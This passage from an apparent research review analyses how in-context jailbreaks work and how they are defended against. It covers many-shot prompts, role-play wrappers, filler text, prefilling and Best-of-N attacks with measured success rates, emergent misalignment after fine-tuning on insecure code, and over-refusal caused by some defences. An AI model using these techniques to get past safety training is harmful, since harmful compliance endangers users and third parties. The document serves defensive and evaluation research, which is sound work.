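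Chen and colleagues measured a steady drift towards harmless prompts, which seems to contradict this result, but they looked at only two dimensions, chosen because harmful and harmless prompts differ most along them. Mishra and colleagues measured distance over all dimensions, and a long prompt changes many things besides refusal, such as the topic and style of the conversation. Examples could easily reduce the refusal signal while moving the activations further away along other dimensions. Comparing the activations along the refusal direction alone would test this.

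Not every success in the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B was harmful compliance. In one sample with 64 examples, the model no longer refused a request for a hacking program, but it described a social media campaign to promote a secure network instead. The model has only 1 billion parameters and may have lost track of the request.

How well text can reproduce the effect of steering may depend on the behaviour. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found that text could almost perfectly reproduce the effect of steering a model to answer in German, but only partly reproduce the effect of steering it away from refusal, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. A model that complies with unsafe requests under steering therefore won't necessarily do so when prompted, or vice versa, since a prompt may work through a mechanism that steering experiments don't test.

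### Examples as temporary training

Chen and colleagues compare examples in the context to fine-tuning. They base this comparison on earlier work that expresses a context token's effect on later computation as a small change to the weights of an MLP. The comparison also suggests that a later example of refusal could counteract the earlier ones, and they use this as a defence.

Under both the belief account and the training account, the effects of examples should add up. But in the belief account, examples select a behaviour that the model already has, while in the training account, they change how the model computes, so they should have the side effects that training has.

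Emergent misalignment is a side effect of this kind, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Most of the effect disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security course. The model apparently learns something about the sort of character who would write such code, as well as how to write it.

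Prompts can have a similar effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cite a study by Afonin and colleagues reporting that narrow examples in the context can make models broadly misaligned. In their own experiment, they put eight openly malicious answers, not limited to a narrow subject, before ordinary chat prompts and had a language model score the replies for malice from 0 to 100. Averaged over four models, the score was 17.5 with the examples, 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 49.9 with an instruction to be evil. The eight examples therefore affected replies to unrelated prompts, but less than the other two methods did. The scores are fairly rough, since their correlation with human ratings was about 0.6.

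Li and colleagues also compared which prompts drew malicious replies. After fine-tuning, prompts drew more malicious replies the closer they were to the training data in the model's internal representations, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and malice. With the eight examples, the average correlation was +0.43. This comparison isn't a fair test of whether examples work as training does, because the distances appear to be measured from the insecure code, which was unrelated to the eight examples. A proper test would put the same examples in the prompt and in the training data.

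There is also evidence that fine-tuning partly selects something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions, present before any fine-tuning, that accounted for much of the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad examples. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment that increased with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4%. If training on bad examples mainly strengthens an existing character, the distinction between selecting a behaviour and learning it is much less sharp.

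### Drifting away from the assistant

A model's character can also shift during a conversation that contains no bad examples. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations over the replies in each role. Then they subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model's replies as the default assistant. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, measures how much the model is behaving like that assistant.

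Next they had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

Lu and colleagues tested whether this drift matters for safety. They gave a model a role and an unrelated question, measured its position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. The model gave harmful answers more often when it had moved further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the assistant role seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not certain.

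Steering shows that the axis has a causal effect. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona got harmful replies 65.3–88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Steering towards the assistant end greatly reduced the harmful replies. The steered model usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing, for example by suggesting a boycott where it had earlier suggested sabotage, so the axis isn't simply the refusal direction.

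Context and steering affect the same measurable quantity here, and work on other traits suggests the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the activation at the last token of a prompt, measured along the direction for a trait, predicts how strongly the reply will show that trait.

In a conversation, the model seems mostly to respond to the user's latest message rather than to evidence accumulated over earlier ones, and to drift because the messages themselves become more emotional or more probing. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message added to a running total, its content should have predicted the movement better than the position. A many-shot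 prompt may work differently, because it repeats the same pattern dozens of times before the request.

### Wrappers and filler text

The belief account loosely fits role and scenario prompts. A wrapper is evidence about the kind of exchange taking place, and updating on it may lead the model to treat an answer as appropriate. But the simple additive formula predicts the effects of these prompts poorly. In the role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues, adding the separate effects of the persona, the scenario and the suffix in log odds predicts about 41% harmful compliance for the full wrapper, roughly half the actual rate.

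The study's rates are averages over many requests and three models, which isn't ideal for this calculation, but the gap is large. Bayes' theorem can accommodate the gap, because two pieces of evidence may be much more informative together than separately. For example, a detective learns little from a ladder in the garden or an open upstairs window alone, but a lot from finding both. However, the formula then needs a separate term for each combination of evidence, and it loses most of its predictive power.

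The effect of filler text is harder to explain with this formula. An essay about start-up companies is no more likely to come before harmful compliance than before a refusal, so the evidence term should be zero however long the essay is. Harmless questions and answers also shouldn't count as evidence, since an assistant that refuses harmful requests would answer the harmless ones the same way. Yet in Kim and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of text made a role instruction far more successful on Llama-3.1-70B, and adding still more essays undid most of the gain. A formula in which evidence only accumulates can't produce a rise followed by a fall.

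Filler is more like steering than like examples, because it seems to shift the model towards or away from refusal without giving it any reason to comply. When Zhao, Fu and colleagues lengthened a model's harmless reasoning about a puzzle, the refusal signal for a harmful request fell, much as it would if someone had subtracted part of the refusal direction. But the effect of filler varies so much with the model and the type of text that no single value of *m* could describe it.

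The belief formula suggests a way to find out what filler changes. An experimenter could measure the full many-shot curve several times, with a different amount of filler each time. If filler makes the model more likely to comply before it sees any examples, it raises *b*. In the worked case, raising *b* from −4 to −3 would lower the crossover from 16 examples to 9. If filler makes the model attend less to the examples, it lowers γ, and halving γ would raise the crossover from 16 examples to 64. Filler could do both, which could help the attack at some lengths and hinder it at others.

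## Which features of an attack matter most?

No single feature matters most in every attack, and almost every feature's effect depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. The largest effects that researchers have isolated come from combining a scenario with response instructions. Much of the other evidence comes from tests that changed several features at once.

### How to measure a feature's importance

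The simplest method is to collect many attacks, record their features and see which ones correlate with success. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) did this with 35,000 jailbreak attempts, labelling each for 37 features that a person could recognise, such as a commanding tone. These correlations suggest what to test, but they don't prove that a feature causes success. If skilled attackers tend to write long prompts and also choose better scenarios, long prompts will succeed more often even if length has no effect. The paper also tries to infer causes by running an algorithm on the pattern of correlations. Such algorithms usually assume that no unrecorded feature affects both the recorded ones and the outcome, which is hard to guarantee for prompts.

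An ablation removes one part of a prompt and keeps the rest, which gives causal evidence about what that part contributes to that prompt. However, it can miss the effects of parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose a prompt contains a role and a scenario, and either alone is enough to bypass refusal. Removing just one changes nothing, so an experimenter who tried only the two separate removals would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removal also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the result, unless neutral text of the same length replaces the removed part.

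Testing every combination of parts avoids the first problem. Chowdhury and colleagues used this method to show that the parts of a role-play wrapper have little effect alone but a much larger effect together. The number of versions to test doubles with each added part, so three parts need 8 versions of each prompt and eight parts need 256. The results also apply only to the parts as the experimenter divided them, and a single part may contain several features.

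Researchers can also change a model's activations while leaving the prompt alone. If the reply changes, those activations can control it, though this doesn't show which words in the prompt affected them. Choosing which activations to change is difficult. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) took four successful attacks and, for each one, set the three most strongly activated internal features to zero. The model still produced harmful content all four times. The paper suggests that strongly active features may have little effect on the output, that other features may compensate for the missing ones, or that its method of tracing features may be inaccurate. Kumar and Ahuja had more success when they chose features by their estimated effect on the reply instead of by how active they were.

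### Predicting whether a new attack will work

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) used both correlation and changes to activations. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts, which presumably include the plain requests, since 35 times 300 is 10,500. They ran these on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used HarmBench's classifier to decide which attempts succeeded.

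For each model, probes were trained to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Half of the attempts in the data were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new prompts from attack types included in the training data, the probes were over 80% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

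Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine of them and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Average accuracy on the unseen attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral, which the researchers describe as having no explicit safety fine-tuning, was the exception.

This is evidence against a single universal jailbreak feature. If every attack worked by changing the same feature, a probe that learned to detect it from nine attacks should also detect it in the tenth. Instead, the probes seem to have learned signals specific to the attacks in their training data. When a probe does worse than guessing, some of the signals that predicted success in the other nine attacks predict failure in the new one.

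The probes may instead have failed because the attack methods differed greatly in how often they worked. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one over 90%. In a hypothetical case where one method works on 90% of requests and another on 10%, a probe could be right 90% of the time by labeling every prompt of the first type a success and every prompt of the second type a failure. Such a probe wouldn't detect anything about why either method works, so it would be useless on an unseen method, even if all the methods shared a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues also say that a universal feature might exist in a form that their probes can't detect.

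Ball and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak stopped most jailbreaks of other types. This could happen even if the attacks change different features, as long as they all weaken the same refusal signal. Restoring that signal would then stop all of them, while a probe that had learned one attack's features would fail on a different attack.

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes had found anything that affects behaviour by shifting the models' activations until a probe predicted success or failure. Shifting them towards success nearly doubled the attack success rate, and shifting them towards failure reduced it. Probes made from small neural networks had larger effects than linear ones, although they were only slightly better at predicting success. The researchers kept only the settings that left scores on a standard knowledge test roughly unchanged,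 so damage to the models doesn't explain the effect.

The researchers made these shifts on 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak, so the results show that the features can affect compliance, but not that jailbreaks work by changing them.

### When length and the number of shots rise together

Two features are confounded when they change together, so that the results can't show which one had the effect. In a many-shot prompt this happens to length and the number of shots by default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every shot is 100 tokens long and that an experimenter measures success rates of 4%, 20% and 40% with 10, 50 and 100 shots. Each extra shot might add 0.4 points, or each extra 1,000 tokens might add 4 points. Both rules fit the first three prompts in this table perfectly, and only the last two can separate them:

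| Prompt | Total tokens | Predicted success if shots matter | Predicted success if length matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 shots of 100 tokens | 1,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 50 shots of 100 tokens | 5,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 shots of 100 tokens | 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 shots of 20 tokens | 2,000 | 40% | 8% |
| 20 shots of 500 tokens | 10,000 | 8% | 40% |

Testing more values of the same kind, such as 200 or 500 shots of 100 tokens, wouldn't help. Even the last two prompts are an imperfect test, since a 20-token answer can't demonstrate the same kind of assistance as a 500-token one. Spreading the same examples through neutral text avoids that problem.

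### Changing one feature of the examples at a time

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested four features of the examples on seven multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Five were open models from the Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL families, and the other two were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. By default the prompts contained eight harmful examples on four topics, and each test changed one feature from there. GPT-5 judged the replies. These are the success rates for the text-only attacks, averaged over the seven models:

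| Feature | Values tested | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful examples | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 23%, 42%, 50%, 59% |
| Harmful share of eight examples | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 23%, 37%, 46%, 50% |
| Number of harmful topics | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 40%, 46%, 50%, 55% |
| Strength | Low, medium, high, very high | 43%, 50%, 59%, 64% |

"Strength" here measures how far an optimiser could alter the examples to make the attack work better, not how harmful the examples are. The strength row is therefore closer to a test of optimised strings than of context. The request was altered in the same way, which may be why 23% of the attacks worked with no examples, so the results show what examples add to another attack. The requests also include some for personal financial and legal advice, so some of the successful attacks may have done little harm.

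The test of harmful share is also confounded, because the total stayed at eight examples and a higher share meant more harmful ones. The first two rows can be used to roughly separate the two effects. Attacks with four harmful examples succeeded 42% of the time, and 37% of the time when four harmless examples were added. The harmless examples therefore lowered the success rate by about 5 points, so most of the rise from 23% to 50% probably comes from the number of harmful examples.

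Harmless examples weakened this attack, although Kim and colleagues found that they could strengthen an attack. The examples may not be comparable. Kim and colleagues used ordinary questions and answers, while Zhang and colleagues count refusals of harmful requests as a typical safe example. Unlike an answer about cooking, a refusal demonstrates the opposite of what the attacker wants.

Zhang and colleagues explain their results with a formula much like Bigelow and colleagues' belief formula, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a harmful answer. They fitted it to some of their measurements and predicted the others with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. This is a good fit, but it gives little evidence about how the features combine. Most of the tests changed one feature from the same starting point, so the data contain few cases where two features could have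 strengthened or weakened each other.

The size of each effect also depends on the range tested. Going from 0 to 12 examples added 36 points, and going from one topic to eight added 15. If the test had started at 4 examples instead of 0, the increase would have been 17 points, about the same as for topics. These results therefore don't show that the number of examples generally matters more than topic diversity.

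Ma, Pan and Farahmand tested modified many-shot prompts in *PANDAS* (2025). Two of their changes altered the invented dialogue around the examples, and the third adjusted the mix of topics. They measured each change separately on Llama-3.1-8B, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge. These are the success rates on AdvBench:

| Version of the prompt | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary many-shot prompt | 32% | 45% | 42% |
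| First dialogue change | 46% | 52% | 48% |
| Second dialogue change | 41% | 47% | 46% |
| Topic mix | 43% | 53% | 48% |
| Both dialogue changes | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| All three changes | 61% | 74% | 58% |

Each change helped at every number of shots. It is less clear whether the changes reinforced each other. At 64 shots, their separate gains add up to 17 points, while the gain from all three together was 29. But at 128 shots the combined gain was about equal to the sum, and at 32 shots it was smaller. On HarmBench, the combined gain was larger than the sum at all three shot counts. Ma and colleagues tested only six of the eight possible combinations, so we can't tell from the results which pairs are responsible for any extra gain.

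More shots didn't always help. Llama's success rate fell between 64 and 128 shots in every row of the table. The sharpest drop, from 74% to 58%, came with all three changes. GLM-4-9B, another open model, reached 34% with eight ordinary shots and 33% with 128. Ma and colleagues suggest that models of this size may make poor use of very long prompts, or that developers may have trained the newer ones against attacks with particular numbers of shots.

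The order of the examples seems to matter little. Ma and colleagues shuffled the examples in 30 successful prompts and found that most still worked on Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. Prompts that had failed kept failing after shuffling. Ma and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, but the results fit the idea that the model responds to the examples as a group.

### Comparing the features

The table brings together the best evidence on each feature, including results from the studies of long prompts and role-play:

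| Feature | Best evidence | Type of test | Models | Does the effect depend on other features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Kim and colleagues: success jumped near 128,000 tokens whether the prompt had 128 examples or 2,048 | Number of examples changed at a fixed length | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B | Yes, on the type of text |
| Number of examples | Anil and colleagues: success on harmful requests rose from about 0% to 39–73% with 205 shots | Number changed, but length rose with it | Claude 2.0 | Yes, on the topics of the examples |
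| Harmfulness of examples | Zhang and colleagues: success rose from 23% to 50% as the harmful share of eight examples rose | Share changed at a fixed total | Seven multimodal models | Probably, since harmless examples can help when there is also a role instruction |
| Diversity of examples | Anil and colleagues: one unrelated topic failed where varied topics worked | Topics changed | Claude 2.0 | Probably, since Kim and colleagues found little consistent effect |
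| Role | Chowdhury and colleagues: added 12 points of harmful compliance to the other two parts of a wrapper | All combinations | Four open models | Yes, about 4 points alone |
| Scenario | Chowdhury and colleagues: added 38 points to the response instructions | All combinations | Four open models | Yes, about 5 points alone |
| Response instructions | Chowdhury and colleagues: added 54 points to the scenario | All combinations | Four open models | Yes, about 12 points alone |
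| Position of the request | Shah and colleagues: harmful answers were most common with the request before the added text | Request moved, text unchanged | Llama-3.1-8B | Not tested, but the pattern differs between models |

(The figures for the role, the scenario and the response instructions alone are averages over three of the four models.)

The table doesn't rank the features, because the studies used different models, requests and judges. The evidence is strongest for the scenario and the response instructions, because it comes from a test of all combinations that measured harmful compliance directly. The evidence on the number of examples covers more models, including commercial ones, but most of those tests increased the number of examples and the length together. The late jump with length appeared clearly in only two of the six open models that Kim and colleagues tested.

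Position can matter a great deal when the added text comes after the start of the assistant's turn, which makes the attack a form of prefilling. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI report that text placed at the opening of the answer raised the share of requests for which the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

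### Judge error

A poor judge can change which features seem to matter, as well as how well an attack seems to work. Ma and colleagues scored every reply twice, once with Llama Guard 3 and once by searching for refusal phrases. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench with 64 shots:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | All three changes | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 42% | 81% | 39 points |
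| Llama Guard 3 | 11% | 13% | 2.5 points |

The changes to the prompt matter a lot on this model by the first measure but hardly at all by the second. Ma and colleagues read the replies and found that the model often wrote something harmless and loosely related to the request, without any refusal phrase, so the changes had mostly altered how the model avoided helping.

Kirch and colleagues also scored replies with StrongREJECT to check their judge. The two judges' scores ranked success rates similarly across attacks and models, with a correlation of 0.82. This makes it less likely that errors specific to one judge explain the results, though both judges could still make the same mistakes.

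The choice of requests can mislead in a similar way. In Ma and colleagues' tests without added text, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 26% of HarmBench requests but only 0.6% of AdvBench requests. They point out that a quarter of HarmBench requests concern copyrighted text, which most models provide without an attack. A feature can raise the success rate less when the model already answers many of the requests.

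### Selecting the attacks that worked

Many studies of how jailbreaks work start with successful prompts, which can make ordinary features look important. For example, if 90% of successful prompts contain a role, but 90% of failed prompts do too, these figures give no evidence that roles help.

Some prompts also succeed by luck. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, repeatedly made small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of harmful requests until a model gave a harmful reply. When they reran each successful text prompt 100 times, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average, with rates from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found no clear link between the changes that worked and the content of the requests, and the models couldn't describe any difference between successful and failed prompts.

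The random changes still helped as a group. After 500 tries per request, they had succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, 22 times the rate from repeating the unchanged request 500 times. But any feature that seemed to explain why one particular prompt worked was probably a coincidence.

Repeated tries also make it more likely that a judge's error will count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attacker who tries one request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by reading every flagged reply themselves.

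The results from Ma and colleagues involve milder selection. They counted an attack as successful if any of three tries worked, so a prompt that works 20% of the time would score 49%. They also tried four placements for each dialogue change and reported the best one. Some of the gain from those changes may therefore be luck, and testing the chosen placements on new requests would show how much.

### Old models

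The features that matter can change when developers train against an attack. Anil and colleagues used 128 shots on Claude 2.0 and got harmful replies to 31% of HarmBench behaviours. Hughes and colleagues later used 100 shots on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got 6.3%. The drop is large, though the two tests used different examples and different parts of HarmBench. None of the results in the comparison table covers the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers have tested all combinations of wrapper parts only on open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

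A feature can still matter on a newer model even if its success rate there is low. The random changes alone needed about 6,000 tries per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 274 with the 100 shots added.

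## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

Several defences greatly reduce the success of context jailbreaks in tests, but most tests cover only one or two types of attack. Developers can train the model differently, add their own text to the prompt, or have a separate classifier check the conversation. Classifiers have faced the hardest tests, but they work only on the topics their developers choose.

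### More safety training

Anil and colleagues measured the many-shot power law at several points during ordinary safety training. The training raised the constant *C*, which made harmful answers less likely at any given number of shots. But the exponent α, which measures how fast the model learns from the examples, stayed about the same.

If *K* is zero, the negative log-likelihood reaches a chosen level *L* when *C*·*n*^(−α) = *L*. The number of shots needed is therefore

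*n* = (*C*/*L*)^(1/α)

With α = 0.5 this is (*C*/*L*)², so doubling *C* multiplies the number of shots by four. The table uses invented values of *C*, with *L* = 1. The lengths assume about 340 tokens per shot, which is roughly the average in the longest prompts from 2024:

| *C* | Shots needed | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 34,000 tokens |
| 20 | 400 | 136,000 tokens |
| 40 | 1,600 | 544,000 tokens |
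| 80 | 6,400 | 2.2 million tokens |

A model with a 4,000-token window would be safe in every row, but one with a million-token window would be safe only in the last. Raising *C* can be enough to keep a model safe if its window stays short. Anil and colleagues point out that an attacker can lower *C* again by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

Anil and colleagues then trained models on many-shot attack prompts of up to ten shots, paired with harmless replies, and tested them on prompts of up to 30 shots. Again *C* rose and α hardly changed. Reinforcement learning gave the same result, even when many-shot attacks made up half of the training prompts. They didn't rule out that other training could lower α, but they expected this to be hard without side effects.

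### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result on Llama-3.1-8B in 2025 by combining input sanitisation with fine-tuning. Sanitisation removes the special tokens that mark user and assistant turns from anything the user sends, so an attacker has to invent replacements. The fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of these used the real role markers and half used invented ones. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve in-context learning.

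This time, fine-tuning did change the slope. Extra shots no longer made the harmful answers more likely on three of the four test sets, and on the fourth they increased the likelihood less than before. With the longest prompts, judges rated no more than 4% of the fine-tuned model's replies inappropriate on any set, down from 21–46% on harmful questions and nearly 100% on insults.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 results to the invented role markers in their training data, but the lengths of the attacks they trained on may matter as much. They trained on attacks of up to 49 shots for harmful questions and 65 for insults, and tested with at most 48. Anil and colleagues tested with three times as many shots as they had trained on. The flat slope therefore shows that the defence works at the lengths it was trained on, but not that it would work against much longer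 attacks.

They estimated that, on the test set where the slope still fell, the attack would start to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this length as out of reach because it is four times the window they used, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model with 128,000 tokens.

The side effects were mostly small. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, and the original scored 7.85, a difference within the margin of error. But in long harmless conversations, judges who saw both models' replies preferred the original's 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18–23%. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

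They also tried activation steering with vectors meant to help the model tell its own words from the user's, but the vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they disrupted normal replies. Activation repair had a similar problem in the role-play study, where some versions made models refuse harmless requests.

### Adding text to the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add text to what the user sends. Anil and colleagues tried two versions of this against a 205-shot attack that succeeded on 61% of deception requests. Putting examples of refusals before the attack cut its success rate to 54%. Putting warnings about jailbreaks both before and after it cut the rate to 2%. They didn't measure how the warnings affected harmless requests.

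The difference may come more from position than from the kind of text, since only the warnings also came after the attack. In 2026 Chen and colleagues tested position directly with a single safety example, a harmful request followed by a refusal. With no defence, 32-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B had a 63.5% success rate on HarmBench. The rate was 58.0% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the attacker's request.

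The defence they propose, SafeEnd, always appends the same example at the end. These are the success rates for 32-shot attacks on HarmBench, as judged by Llama Guard 3:

| Model | No defence | Ten refusal examples | One example at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

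The rates stayed about as low with 256 shots on the two smaller models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The example added about 0.05 seconds to a reply on Llama-3.1-8B. On seven ability tests for each of the four models in the table, no score fell by more than 0.7 points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 0.4 points in three of four tests, and from 1.6% to 3.2% in the fourth.

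In models like these, later text doesn't affect activations at earlier tokens. The defence therefore can't literally be a small training step that moves the activations at the request back to the safe side, as Chen and colleagues explain it. The example must act after the request, most likely at the assistant start, where many-shot attacks weaken the refusal signal. This would also explain why the defence works best when the example is at the end.

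The defence cut the success rate of the two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, to exactly 0.0% on all four models and both sets of requests, which seems almost too good. One possible reason is that the model sometimes responds to the appended example instead of the attacker's request, which the judge would count as safe. This can't happen often with ordinary requests, or the ability scores would have dropped. The example is also fixed, so an attacker who knew about it could write prompts with it in mind, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

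### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to treat a request wrapped in extra text, such as a role-play, like the same request asked plainly. It trains on pairs of plain and wrapped prompts. If the model refuses the plain prompt but answers the wrapped one, training uses the refusal as the correct reply to both.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model to treat a wrapped prompt, one with extra text added, like the plain prompt. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model replies to the plain prompt and then learns to give the same reply to the wrapped one. In activation consistency training, the model learns to have the same activations on both prompts. This method compares activations only on the tokens that both prompts share at the end, so it mostly changes what the model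 computes just before it replies.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on replies cut the attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table shows averages over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful:

| Trained on | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Replies | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

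Training on activations had almost no effect on harmless requests, but it left many jailbreaks working. Training on replies stopped most jailbreaks but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless requests to the training would help, but they left these out to compare the methods separately.

Han and colleagues changed where the replies come from. In their on-policy version, the model reads the wrapped prompt and writes its own reply, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, scores each token. The training penalty for a token is

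log P(token | wrapped prompt) − log P(token | plain prompt)

where the first probability comes from the model in training and the second from the frozen copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model opens with "Sure", giving it a probability of 0.6, while the copy gives it 0.001. The penalty is log 600, or about 6.4, so training makes that opening much less likely. If the model opens with "Sorry" at a probability of 0.3 and the copy gives it 0.9, the penalty is about −1.1, which makes a refusal more likely. The model learns from the mistakes it currently makes, so the training keeps up as it changes.

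To test this, they trained a second language model to attack each defended model, rewarding it for prompts that got useful harmful answers. It had eight sessions of up to five attempts on each of 83 requests. The table compares this attacker's success rate with scores on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions:

| Model | Attack success: untrained | Fixed replies | On-policy | GPQA: untrained | Fixed replies | On-policy |
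|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |

(The paper's text gives other figures for the fixed-reply method. These are from its detailed results.)

The on-policy method stopped nearly every attack, but it sometimes lowered capability scores considerably. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on maths, despite the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. Qwen3-4B kept its science and maths scores but lost 16 points on an instruction-following test.

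The 0.0% for gpt-oss-20b with fixed replies means little. The model scored 3.5% on questions where guessing would get about 25%, so it had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Han and colleagues may have trained it too heavily. They made five to nine passes over the data with this method, while Irpan and colleagues made one.

All the attacks in the on-policy study were roles and scenarios, so the results don't show whether the method would stop long many-shot prompts or filler text. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about prompts that contain examples in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They put harmless biographical facts about a person before a question, which can lead a model to take on that person's identity and views. They trained Gemma 3 27B on fixed replies, using only facts about Hitler, then tested it with 44 personas. The model no longer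 took on any of them, including the 43 it hadn't seen in training.

Training on jailbreaks also made the model less likely to agree with a user's wrong answers, but the benefit doesn't always extend to other threats. When Gautam and colleagues used activation-based methods to stop the model from sounding distressed after repeated rejection, it sounded more distressed and refused fewer harmful requests.

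### When the context should count

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a request the same way with or without added text, which assumes that the text is irrelevant. That assumption is reasonable when no purpose could justify the request, but wrong for many dual-use requests. For example, if a user asks how to get into a locked phone, the model might ignore their explanation that the phone is their own. If it would normally help with the plain request, it might also ignore an admission that the phone belongs to an ex-partner.

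Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their results on harmless requests suggest that it is real. The three capability tests in the on-policy study would not detect it because they contain no harmless requests placed inside stories or roles. A better test would use matched prompts. Some pairs would put a harmful and a harmless request in the same wrapper, and the model should refuse only the harmful one. Other pairs would put the same dual-use request in two contexts, and the model's answer should depend on the stated purpose. Developers could train on both kinds of pairs, but someone would have to decide which details should affect the answer.

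Consistency training also depends on the model replying well to the plain prompt. If the model already answers a harmful request when asked plainly, the training will teach it to answer the wrapped version too. Irpan and colleagues removed such cases from their data. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing faults.

### Separate classifiers

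Developers can place a safety classifier in three positions:

- An input classifier reads the prompt before the model replies.
- An output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it.
- An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt.

Separate classifiers can catch unsafe text even when the chat model doesn't refuse. A wrapper weakens refusal in the model that reads it, but a separate classifier has its own weights and its own task. Telling the chat model to play a character doesn't change what the classifier was trained to do, and an output classifier may never see the wrapper. However, in the LongGuard study, neutral padding made 15 classifiers miss far more unsafe text.

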